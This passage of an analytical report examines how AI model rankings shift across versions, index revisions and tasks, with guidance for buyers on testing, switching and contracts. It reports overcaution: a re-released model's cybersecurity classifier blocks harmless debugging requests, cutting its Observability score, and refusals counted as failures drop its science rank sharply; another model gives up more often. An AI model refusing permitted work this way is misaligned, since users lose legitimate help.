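A smaller reversal appears in reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a program does without its source code. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 88 such challenges in the same scaffold. Claude Opus rose from 51.8% in version 4.5 to 62.4% in version 4.7, while OpenAI's model fell from 54.7% with GPT-5 to 48.8% with GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore went from leading by about three challenges to trailing by about twelve. A three-challenge lead is too small to show that GPT-5 was better than Opus 4.5,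 so the two companies may have been tied before Anthropic took a clear lead.

GPT-5.4 gave up in 24% of its failed attempts, compared with 2% for GPT-5. It also used more of its budget on each step, so it reached the limit after fewer steps. Neither change means it was worse than GPT-5 at understanding programs.

### The re-release of Fable 5

Results can also change when a vendor re-releases the same model with a new filter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that it scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test from the company that also runs APEX-Agents, while Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 45.3%. The US government then restricted access to Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the restrictions ended on June 30, and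 Anthropic restored worldwide access on July 1.

The re-released version had a new safety classifier for cybersecurity. It blocked more requests than before, including harmless ones about programming and debugging, and sent them to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the scores from June and July:

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
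| APEX-SWE, Integration (building and connecting systems) | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, Observability (debugging from logs and similar data) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The overall APEX-SWE score is the average of its two categories, so the 19-point fall in Observability accounts for almost 10 of the 11 points lost. A generally weaker model would probably have lost points on the professional tasks too. The pattern is consistent with a filter that misclassifies debugging as hacking, since both involve looking for faults in a running system.

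The 19-point loss also suggests that the filter intervened often. If Opus 4.8 solved 45% of the debugging tasks, its average for the whole benchmark, the filter would have had to send about 79% of them to Opus to produce this loss. The true share could be lower if Opus is weaker at debugging than at other work, or if handing over mid-task causes additional failures.

Fable 5 kept first place on APEX-SWE, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8, so a buyer who looked only at the rank would not have noticed any change. The order later changed in Observability, the affected category. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* lists Opus 5 first there with 63.5%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 59.0% and Fable 5 with 54.2%. In Integration, Fable 5.1 leads with 68.1%, ahead of Opus 5 with 64.0%. If the scores are comparable, the original Fable 5's 69.67% from June would still be the highest in Observability.

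### Prompts, training, filters and size

Four kinds of change can make a successor better or worse at a fixed task, and several of them often happen at once.

A prompt that suited the older version may not suit the new one. If the loss shrinks or disappears with another prompt, the successor still has the ability. GPT-5 Mini's results with UMBRELA and EXAM suggest this, as do results on the harder challenges in Benkraouda and colleagues' study. There, GPT-5.4 trailed GPT-5 by 5 points with the standard prompt, but by less than 1 point (45.8% to 46.6%) with a prompt that made the models alternate between reasoning and action. The company in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* adapts its prompts when it chooses a replacement, to avoid judging a candidate by a prompt written for another model. Using a model also involves testing it again after every update.

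Vendors also change post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions, format its answers and decide when to stop, and the effect can be narrow. In Xu and Wu's study, IFBench accuracy fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol when the scoring program required the exact format, but by only 0.04 points when it ignored superficial formatting. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the difference, but software that expects an exact format would fail more often. GPT-5.4's tendency to give up probably also comes from post-training. Outsiders can only infer this from the model's behaviour because, as Pu and colleagues point out, a version label doesn't separate changes in training from changes in the model's architecture or in how the vendor runs it.

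Safety filters are another cause and, as on GDPx, the measured loss depends on how the tester counts blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and ranked second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, the filter did not change the order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 scored lower both over all tasks (22.0% against 24.0%) and on the tasks it answered itself (22.8% against 23.8%).

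A company that pins its software to one version of Fable may still see its results change, because the filters and the model that handles blocked requests can both change without a new model name. Anthropic says it has been adjusting the filters since the first release of Fable 5 and is trying to reduce false alarms. In July, Opus 4.8 took over the blocked requests, but *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also from Anthropic, describes a filter that sends biology requests to Opus 5.

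Model size can also change within a product line. Names such as Mini and Flash indicate a product's place in the vendor's range, not a fixed number of parameters. Among open models, Gemma went from 7 billion parameters in version 1.1 to 9 billion in version 2, and Sheng and Lu measured an average gain of 20 points, which may come partly from the larger size and partly from better training. In the grading study, Qwen grew from 7 billion parameters in version 2.5 to 8 billion in version 3 and 9 billion in version 3.5, yet its exact agreement with UMBRELA fell both times, so a reduction in size can't be the reason. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, so outsiders can't rule out a reduction in size for GPT-5 Mini.

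## How often the leading model changes

Since late 2025, the typical leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has kept first place for five to seven weeks.

These figures depend on the counting rule. Here, a model takes first place on its release date if it scores higher than every model already out. In a tie, the existing leader stays first, and all reasoning settings of a model count as one model.

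### Leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The data that Epoch AI accessed on September 1, 2026 give these leaders:

| First place from | Model | ECI | Lead over previous leader | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 | 42 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 | 23 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 | 56 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 | 28 |
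| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 | 49 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 | 47 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 84 by September 1 |

The median time in first place was 47 days. Fable 5 may have led for slightly longer than 84 days, but that was already the longest time, so the median would stay the same. New leaders beat the previous leader by a median of 2.0 points.

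The leading vendor changed less often than the leading model. In three of the six changes after GPT-5 Pro, one OpenAI model replaced another, and OpenAI held first place for 180 consecutive days from December 2025. The six changes would have fallen on the same dates without OpenAI's Pro versions, because the standard GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have taken first place instead, though the first two by less than 0.3 points.

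Some of these changes may be estimation error, because from Gemini 3 Pro on, every new leader's 90% interval overlaps with that of the model it replaced. The index also does not account for availability. It counts Fable 5 as the leader continuously from its release on June 9, although US restrictions limited access to it for part of that month.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out within days of each other at the start of September. Lee's scores of 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra suggest that Fable 5.1 led only briefly. Mantell and Stewart reported that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first on October 23 with 169 points, one ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Astra remained the leader under the rule for ties. The lead therefore changed seven or eight times in just over a year, depending on whether Fable 5.1 counts. By November 25 the highest score was 173, so the lead has probably changed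 again.

### Leaders on the Artificial Analysis index

A list of the models that have led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has to be compiled from scattered reports. The news site The Decoder reported the January 2026 scores when version 4.0 came out, and its article *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives the February scores. A copy of the May 31 leaderboard, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, covers the spring, and a July 17 post by Artificial Analysis (2026) covers the early summer.

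The entry for July 24 comes from a weaker source, Performance Golf's *Claude Opus 5 ranks first in latest Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), but Opus 5 also leads Fable 5 by one point in Artificial Analysis' own scores from September. The other dates from February on are Epoch's release dates.

| First place from | Model | Score | Nearest other model | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
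| January 2026 or earlier | GPT-5.2 | 50 | Claude Opus 4.5, 49 | unclear |
| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | GPT-5.2, 51 | 14 |
| February 19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | 63 |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 | 60 | Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 57 | 35 |
| May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 12 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 | 45 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 39 |

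Artificial Analysis revised the index in June, so Fable 5 could lead with a lower score than Opus 4.8 had earlier. Fable 5.1 then took first place on September 1 with 66 points.

The median of the six known times is 37 days, and the median margin is one point. The list has seven leader changes in eight months, including the one to Fable 5.1. Seven is a minimum, because another model could have led for a few weeks between two reports. Counting ties would add Opus 4.7, which tied Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in April. By November another vendor's model ranked above OpenAI's, since Artificial Analysis described GPT-6.2 Astra as second-ranked on its release.

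The two indexes often disagreed about which model was leading. Between February 5 and September 1, they ranked the same vendor first on 119 of 208 days, and the same model first on only 45. In February, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview four points ahead of every other model, but it ranked fourth on Epoch's index at its release.

### How quickly a rank falls

A model's rank falls as newer models come out, even if its own results stay the same. When GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, it ranked second of the 151 models Epoch tracked, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. By November 25, 2026, it was tied for 44th of 242. The ranks between these dates follow from the September scores and the release dates:

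| Date | Models ahead of GPT-5.2 | Its rank |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | 1 | 2 |
| End of February 2026 | 4 | 5 |
| End of April | 9 | 10 |
| End of June | 14 | 15 |
| End of July | 23 | 24 |
| September 1 | 28 | 29 |
| November 25 | 43 | 44 (tied) |

Nine models passed it in July alone. Former leaders fell in the same way. In the November snapshot, GPT-5 Pro, which was first in October 2025, ranked 65th, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked 55th.

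GPT-5.2's score is a better measure than its rank of how far it has fallen behind. The model was about 2 points behind the leader at its release and 18 points behind in November 2026. Rank also depends on how many similar models vendors release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes on the same day in July, and all three ranked above GPT-5.2, so it dropped three places.

### The arithmetic of leapfrogging

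A model keeps its lead until a competitor releases one that matches or beats it. How long this takes depends on the size of the lead, how fast the competitor's models improve and how often it releases them.

Let m be the leader's margin over the competitor's current model, g the competitor's average progress per year, and T the time between its releases in years. Each release then gains gT points on average. The competitor takes the lead with its kth release, where k is the smallest whole number for which

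k × gT > m

If the competitor last released a model a time s before the leader came out, the lead lasts for kT − s.

Epoch currently estimates that the best models improve by 14 points a year. If a competitor improves at that rate and releases a model every 60 days, each release adds 14 × 60/365 = 2.3 points. A 2-point lead therefore ends with the competitor's next release, and a 5-point lead ends with its third, since two releases add only 4.6 points. If the competitor's last release came out 20 days before the leading model, these leads last 40 and 160 days.

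Releasing models more often doesn't necessarily end a lead sooner. If the competitor releases a model every 30 days but improves no faster over the year, each release adds only 1.15 points, so it needs two releases to make up 2 points. If its last release again came 20 days before the leader's, its next two come 10 and 40 days after the leader's, so the lead also lasts 40 days.

A lead represents roughly m/g days of progress, which is 52 days for a 2-point lead and 130 days for a 5-point lead. The 52 days are close to the measured median of 47, but this doesn't confirm the rule, because the steps between successive leaders must add up to the trend.

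The number of leader changes per year is the annual rise in the best score divided by the average gain each new leader makes. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, the lead changes seven times when the average gain is 2 points, but only twice when it is 7. Frequent changes therefore partly reflect vendors' decision to release many small updates, and don't by themselves show that progress is fast.

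Competition also shortens leads. If n competitors each release a model every T days, at unrelated times, the next release comes after T/(n + 1) days on average. For T = 60, the average wait is 30 days with one competitor and 10 with five. Not every release will be good enough to lead, but more developers are now close to the top. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two developers held the top of the Artificial Analysis index. In July 2026, six had a model above 50 points, and the leader scored 60.

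Releases vary too much for this arithmetic to predict when a particular lead will end. Fable 5's lead of 0.77 points equaled 20 days of average progress, yet it lasted at least 84 days. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out during that time but scored 1.4 and 0.9 points lower. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead equaled 82 days of average progress but lasted 47. Google's best score on the index rose from about 157 in early September to 166 in October, a gain equal to almost eight months of average progress, but Google was still 3 points behind.

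### When the index changes

The leading model can also change because the publisher revises the index. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions between January and November 2026, four of them from September. The October version kept none of the August version's nine tests unchanged.

In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers. Most models' scores moved by less than a point and the same models stayed on top, according to its August 6 post (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the usual gap between first and second place.

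The two revisions in early September mattered much more. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that on September 3, under version 4.1.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 61 points, five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Under version 4.2, released a day later, Fable 5.1 was still first, but Astra was second, four points ahead of Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Under version 4.3, released on September 7, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 and Astra 53 points each and Sol 47.

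Fable 5.1's five-point lead disappeared within four days without a new release from either company. Over the same period, Astra's lead over its predecessor, Sol, grew from zero to six points. A customer deciding whether to upgrade from Sol would have reached different conclusions on September 3 and September 7.

The new tests explain part of this. Version 4.2 added GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents, with a weight of 10%. Astra scored 33.2% on it, compared with 28.2% for Sol and 26.2% for Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, also weighted at 10%. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points on that test. Each of the two tests now raises Astra's total by about 0.7 points relative to Fable 5.1's.

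Another new test, AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, favoured Fable 5.1, so other changes must have helped Astra too. The combined weight of GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, two tests on which Astra had done worse than Sol, fell from 34% to 15%. Artificial Analysis also changed how it computed some of the scores, so part of the shift may come from scoring the same work differently.

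Artificial Analysis revised the index because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on GPQA Diamond, which it removed, and because it wanted more private test questions that developers can't train on. Several changes came at once partly because it had held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. A later version gives Astra 57 points, so the same model has had scores of 61, 53 and 57 in about three months.

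Epoch's updates can also reorder older models. In the September data, GPT-5 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 150.3 points to 150.0. In the November data, Opus 4.5 led by 152 to 151. The difference is well within the error of both scores. Updates can also change a list of past leaders in this way, especially where a model led by less than a point.

### When the work changes

A change in a task's documents, questions or data can also put a different model first, even if the models and the scoring rule stay the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets whose items have dates, such as patents to classify and security flaws to rate. They grouped the results by the year of each item and used the results from past years to pick a model for the next year.

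Suppose model A scores 80%, 78%, 76% and 74% on items from four successive years, and model B scores 70%, 73%, 76% and 79%. A has the higher average, 77% to 74.5%, so someone who pools all the years would choose A. But B was 5 points ahead in the last year and will probably score higher than A in the next.

Thomas and colleagues found such reversals between models of different sizes, between similar models from different developers, and between leading commercial models and open ones. Predicting next year's score from the latest year alone gave an average error about a third lower than using the average of all past years. Methods that took dates into account also roughly halved how often the chosen model scored more than 2 points below the best one available.

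A lower forecasting error doesn't always lead to a better choice of model. With monthly data, using only the latest month reduced the error by about a fifth but did not improve model selection. Much of the error was common to all the models. If next month's items are harder for every model, a forecast that anticipates this is more accurate, but the models' ranking stays the same.

GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna both did worse at predicting citations on newer research papers but better at answering questions on newer news articles, so the direction of change depends on the task. The selection results come from older open models and data spanning many years, so they don't show how often the order of current leaders would change within a few months.

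*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that forecast numerical series, such as river levels and bicycle availability. The models had to submit each forecast before the real value existed, which rules out leaked answers. Their ranking differed considerably from those on older benchmarks with fixed data. However, the live test also uses different datasets, so the passage of time may explain only part of the difference.

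### Whether leaders on narrow tasks change more often

It is unclear whether first place changes more often on narrow tasks than on general indexes. In the best available comparison, for 2025, SWE-bench Verified had 13 new records, but only six exceeded the estimated effect of luck. Epoch's general index had seven new leaders that year. A team could also set a record on SWE-bench Verified by improving the scaffold around an existing model.

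The leading model could change more or less often on a narrow benchmark than on a general index. A narrow benchmark usually has fewer items, so its leader is more likely to change by chance. But one release can raise the score on a single task much more than the average across many tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a lead that large takes longer to overcome.

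A model can also keep its lead on a narrow task after its successor is released. When Astra came out, its predecessor Sol still had the highest rating of any model for the presentation of its work on AA-Briefcase, even though Astra was better at the analysis.

First place can also become permanent when a test is too easy. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is now 100%, so later models can tie for first but not take it. A table of records would show a stable leader, but buyers could no longer use it to tell which model is better at difficult mathematics.

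The leading model changed on GDPx and on Epoch's own work tasks between two rounds in autumn 2026, but each case covers only one interval. A proper comparison would need to follow many narrow tasks over the same months, with unchanged tests and enough items to tell whether a new leader is better or ahead by chance.

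## Choosing, buying and replacing models when rankings change

A company that uses an AI model to answer 100,000 customer requests a month has to choose a model, decide whether to switch when a newer one comes out, and replace its model when the vendor withdraws it. A general index helps it shortlist models at the start. The later decisions depend mostly on its own tests and on how much a correct answer is worth.

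### Using an index to draw up a shortlist

How far down an index the company should look depends on the gaps between the scores. Suppose the index and the company's task correlate at 0.73 across all models, and one standard deviation is 20 points, as on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the formula from the first section, these are the chances that the lower-ranked of two models is better at the task:

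| Gap on the index | Chance that the lower-ranked model is better |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 43% |
| 10 points | 35% |
| 20 points | 22% |
| 40 points | 7% |

Dropping a model because it is 5 points behind is therefore almost arbitrary, while dropping one that is 40 points behind is rarely a mistake. For gaps in between, the decision depends on how much it costs to test another candidate. A much cheaper model can be worth testing even if it is 20 points behind, because the index doesn't include price.

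The company can also rule out models that cost too much, store data in the wrong country or refuse too many of its requests. Without such criteria, the list of candidates may stay long. In MÖVE, a German public-sector benchmark, 16 models shared the leading tier for question answering.

### What 21 Rails tasks can distinguish

The next step is to test the shortlist on the company's own work. The team behind Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, publishes a test of this kind. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, gave 17 models 21 small programming tasks from one application, with three attempts at each, and used hidden checks to mark the results. These are four of the models:

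| Model | Runs solved, of 63 | Success rate | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | 92% | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 92% | $1.90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 90% | $2.32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52 | 83% | $0.05 |

If all 63 runs were independent, Fable 5.1's lead over GLM 5.3 Flash would be 1.6 standard deviations, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. But the runs are not fully independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Three of Fable 5's six failures were on one task that resembled a report on security holes, and three of Fable 5.1's five failures were on the one task, out of 21, that it never solved.

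With t tasks, k attempts at each and a correlation c between attempts at the same task, the runs are worth

tk / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones. Fable 5.1's results imply a c between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on how its other two failures fell. Its 63 runs are therefore worth only 24 to 29. If the same holds for GLM 5.3 Flash, the lead shrinks to about one standard deviation. Fable 5.1's lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash, which came last with 65%, is still about 2.5 standard deviations, so the test can separate the top of the list from the bottom but not from the middle.

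Kryukov and Petrov note that the number of runs is small. Fable 5.1 completed around 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs, and they consider its official result unlucky. The difference is only about two runs.

### How many tasks a buyer needs

A test has 80% power if it detects a real difference four times out of five. For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂, and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent tasks this takes is

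n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 92% and 83%, the result is 7.84 × 0.2147/0.0081, or about 210 tasks per model. If both models attempt the same tasks and their results correlate at 0.5, about 110 tasks are enough.

| Success rates | Tasks, independent results | Tasks, results correlated at 0.5 |
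|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 30 |
| 92% and 83% | 210 | 110 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 150 |
| 83% and 80% | 2,600 | 1,300 |

At the Rails prices, running 210 tasks would cost about $250 with Fable 5.1 and $11 with GLM 5.3 Flash. Collecting the tasks and working out how to mark them probably costs far more, so repeated attempts can be worthwhile even though each adds less information than a new task. With three attempts per task and a c of 0.6, the company would need about 150 tasks instead of 210, but about 460 runs.

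The tasks should be a random sample of the company's real requests. If staff pick the requests they remember, they will probably pick too many unusual ones. The company should also keep the set private and replace part of it from time to time, because tasks can leak and customers' questions change.

A test can also become too easy. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both failed the same Rails task, and the team is now preparing larger tasks because the current ones leave little room for improvement. If all the candidates score above 95% on a fair sample of the company's requests, the company can choose by price.

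### When switching pays

Suppose the company has chosen a model, and a few months later a new one gets 3 percentage points more of the requests right. Each correct answer is worth $0.50. The monthly gain is

100,000 × 0.03 × $0.50 = $1,500

Before switching, the company has to revalidate its system, which means adapting the prompts, testing the new model and checking the software that uses its answers. If this costs $6,000, the new model must keep its advantage for four months to pay for itself. In general, switching pays if the monthly gain times the number of months it is expected to last exceeds the cost of revalidation.

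The monthly gain should also include any change in running costs. If the new model costs one cent more per request, the gain falls from $1,500 to $500 and the company needs a year to recover the $6,000. If it costs one cent less, the company needs only 2.4 months. A switch can pay for itself even if accuracy doesn't improve. Fable 5.1 matched Opus 5 on the Rails tasks but cost $0.71 less per run, so a company with similar work would recover $6,000 after about 8,400 runs.

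Regressions can cancel the gain. Suppose the 3-point improvement consists of 9% of requests that only the new model gets right, minus 6% that only the old model got right. If each new failure costs an extra $0.25 because customers had come to rely on the answer, the 9,000 newly correct answers save $4,500 a month at $0.50 each, and the 6,000 new failures cost $4,500 at $0.75 each.

The calculation also assumes that the 3-point gain is known. With these shares of gains and regressions, a test needs about 1,300 requests to detect a 3-point gain with 80% power. Even if the whole $6,000 went into marking, the budget would be about $4.60 per request, or $2.30 per answer. A test on 210 requests would have a standard error of 2.7 points, nearly as large as the gain.

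### What a half-life of six weeks measures

The expected number of months is the hardest part to estimate. In *Teams are moving to new models*, Cawley (2026) reported data from Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway passes requests from applications to many vendors' models. In that data, AI models have a half-life of about six weeks, and most traffic runs on models less than two months old.

If a new model's advantage lasted only six weeks, the company would gain about $2,100 from switching, less than the $6,000 cost of revalidation. But the half-life describes traffic, which can shift for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

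A model can lose share without losing customers when total volume grows. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, processed 82% of all Kimi tokens on Vercel's gateway by the last week of July 2026. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) reports that this was almost entirely new demand and that the older Kimi models lost little volume. Total volume on the gateway grew by 59% that month. At that rate, a model that kept every customer and processed the same number of tokens each month would lose half its share in about six and a half weeks.

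Price is another factor in choosing a model. The average price per token fell by 13.6% in July, and Vercel attributes the whole decline to customers choosing different models. Three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix within the month. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, so its customers are probably quicker to switch than a company that must revalidate a system first.

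Customer retention is a more direct measure of what buyers do. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz (2026) found that between less than 10% and about 40% of a model's customers remain until the fifth month, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary business software. This doesn't show how long one model stays better than another at a task, because customers may leave without testing either.

The new model's advantage over the old one is what matters to the company. That advantage lasts for as long as the company would otherwise have kept the old model, even if a third model takes first place in the meantime. But a third model may make it better to wait and switch only once.

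### How often to replace a model

We can estimate a sensible interval if we assume that the best available model for the task improves steadily by d points a month. Let w be the monthly value of one point and C the cost of a replacement. A company that switches to the best model every T months is on average dT/2 points behind, so its monthly cost is

wdT/2 + C/T

This cost is lowest when T = √(2C/(wd)). In the example, one point is worth $500 a month and C is $6,000. If the best model improves by half a point a month on this task, the best interval is √48, or about 7 months, at a cost of about $1,700 a month. Switching every six weeks would cost about $4,500 a month and switching once a year would cost $2,000, so waiting somewhat too long is much cheaper than switching far too often.

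Progress on a narrow task is less regular than the formula predicts, and a new model can be worse than the one it replaces. The formula is more useful for planning how often to look at new models than for deciding whether to adopt a particular one.

A company can't test every new model. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), about 1.8 models a day appeared on its platform, which offers models from many vendors. A company could limit its tests to events such as a retirement notice, a large price cut, or a clear gain on a benchmark that resembles its task.

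### Sending each task to a different model

A company can use routing, which means sending each kind of request to the model that handles it best. Large customers of Vercel's gateway do this routinely. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) reports that in April, teams with 1,000 to 10,000 requests a month regularly used three models on average, and teams with more than 10 million used 35. Teams about the size of the company in the example used five to eight.

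One application often uses different models for different tasks. A cheap model may classify the request, a stronger one answer it and a fast one summarise the answer. Vendors' shares of tokens also vary by type of work. Anthropic's models processed 71% of the tokens in back-office work but 7% in consumer applications, where Google led with 28%. These shares reflect price as well as quality, so they don't show which model is best at each kind of work.

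Suppose 70,000 of the company's requests are routine and 30,000 are hard. A strong model costs 5 cents per request and gets 95% of the routine requests and 85% of the hard ones right. A cheap model costs half a cent and gets 94% and 70% right.

| | Correct answers | Value | Model cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | 92,000 | $46,000 | $5,000 | $41,000 |
| Cheap model for routine requests | 91,300 | $45,650 | $1,850 | $43,800 |

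Routing improves the result by $2,800 a month, although it produces 700 fewer correct answers. The company has to subtract the cost of sorting the requests and maintaining a second model from that gain. If the cheap model needs its own $6,000 revalidation every six months, that costs another $1,000 a month.

Routing by price is easier to justify than routing by small differences in quality. The tenfold price difference in the example is certain, but a 3-point lead on one kind of request takes over a thousand test cases to establish. If a company divides its work into five categories and picks the top scorer on 40 examples of each, its choices will mostly reflect chance.

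The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half while usage kept growing, according to CXM (2026). It changed the default model for its staff and sent routine tasks to cheaper open-weight models, though engineers could still choose any model. Reusing stored input, which vendors charge less for, saved about as much as the change of models. The report doesn't measure whether the quality of the work changed.

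Some tasks don't need a model that writes text. *TypeSafe Jev* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that returns only decisions, each with a confidence score, and that Vercel's customers adopted faster than any previous model. A company could use such scores for routing, accepting confident decisions and sending the others to a stronger model or a person. It would first have to check on its own requests that confident decisions are right more often than less confident ones.

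Routing also has to handle failures. About 3.5% of the requests on Vercel's gateway succeeded only after the first attempt failed because of an error, a rate limit or a timeout and the gateway sent the request elsewhere. At that rate, the company in the example would have 3,500 such requests a month. If they go to a different model, the company needs to test that model too.

### What to put in the contract

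Vendors may offer a discount for a commitment of a year or more. Suppose the company spends $5,000 a month on its model, and a 12-month commitment would save it 10%, or $6,000 in total. The commitment rules out a switch to a competitor that is 3 points better. If such a competitor appears after x months, the switch would have brought in

$1,500 × (12 − x) − $6,000

by the end of the year. This exceeds the $6,000 discount only if x is less than four, so the company should accept the discount unless it expects a better competitor within four months. With a 20% discount, the commitment would be at least as good whenever the competitor appeared. Short contracts are therefore not always the better choice, and the right length depends on what the vendor charges for flexibility.

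A commitment to spend a certain amount with a vendor is less risky than a commitment to one model, because the company can still move to the successor. Whatever the length, these terms make a later replacement easier:

- The buyer can move to any of the vendor's other models without a new negotiation.
- The vendor announces a retirement early enough for a full test and a gradual changeover, and keeps both versions available meanwhile.
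- The vendor gives notice of changes to safety filters.
- The buyer keeps its prompts, logs and marked test cases in a form that it can use with another vendor.

Many companies buy an application and leave the choice of model to its supplier. Their contract can specify results instead of a model, for example 90% correct on 200 of the company's own test cases. The threshold has to allow for sampling error, because a system that truly gets 92% right would fail this test about one time in eight, and one that gets 88% right would pass about one time in five. The contract should also require the supplier to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

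### Rules for public buyers

US federal agencies have similar instructions. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* quotes its instruction to pay attention to data portability and long-term interoperability, which make it easier to change vendors.

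Agencies should buy on the basis of performance and avoid lock-in by writing clear, specific requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Management and Budget adopted Memorandum*. The memorandum covers procurement from market research to contract closeout, including performance monitoring. OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (July 2026) describes it as the federal procurement requirements for AI, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum.

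These instructions suit a market where the best model keeps changing, but a preference for American products narrows the choice. Several of the cheap open-weight models that private companies use for routine work, such as GLM and Kimi, are Chinese.

Public buyers in the European Union can use model clauses for AI contracts, which a Commission-supported group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary and mainly translate the EU's AI Act into contract terms. They don't cover matters such as acceptance and payment, so buyers still have to write their own terms for testing a replacement model elsewhere in the contract.

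### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Once a company is using a model, it has to control when that model changes. Vendors offer two kinds of model names. An alias points to the vendor's currently recommended version, so the model can change without the customer doing anything. A pinned identifier refers to one fixed version. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) covers both kinds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

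Pinning matters because the effects of a model change can be hard to trace. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* notes that changing models can affect response times, spending and failure rates without an obvious change in the code. An engineer who sees failures rise will probably look first for a fault in the company's own software. If the company has pinned the model version, the engineer can rule out a version change as the cause.

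But pinning only delays replacement. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists shutdowns of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and a deadline for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all within two weeks. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a company that adopted it immediately could use it for about 16 months.

A retirement date also changes the switching calculation. If the current model has four months left, the company must pay $6,000 to revalidate a replacement by then anyway. Switching now instead of at the deadline earns $1,500 a month for four months and adds no revalidation cost, provided the new model won't need replacing sooner as a result. The company would have reason to wait if an even better model were likely to appear before the deadline.

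The company should plan the switch by counting back from the old model's retirement date. If it needs three weeks to test the candidates, three to adapt the prompts and test again, four for a gradual changeover and another four in which it can still return to the old model, it has to start 14 weeks before that date.

### Testing and introducing the successor

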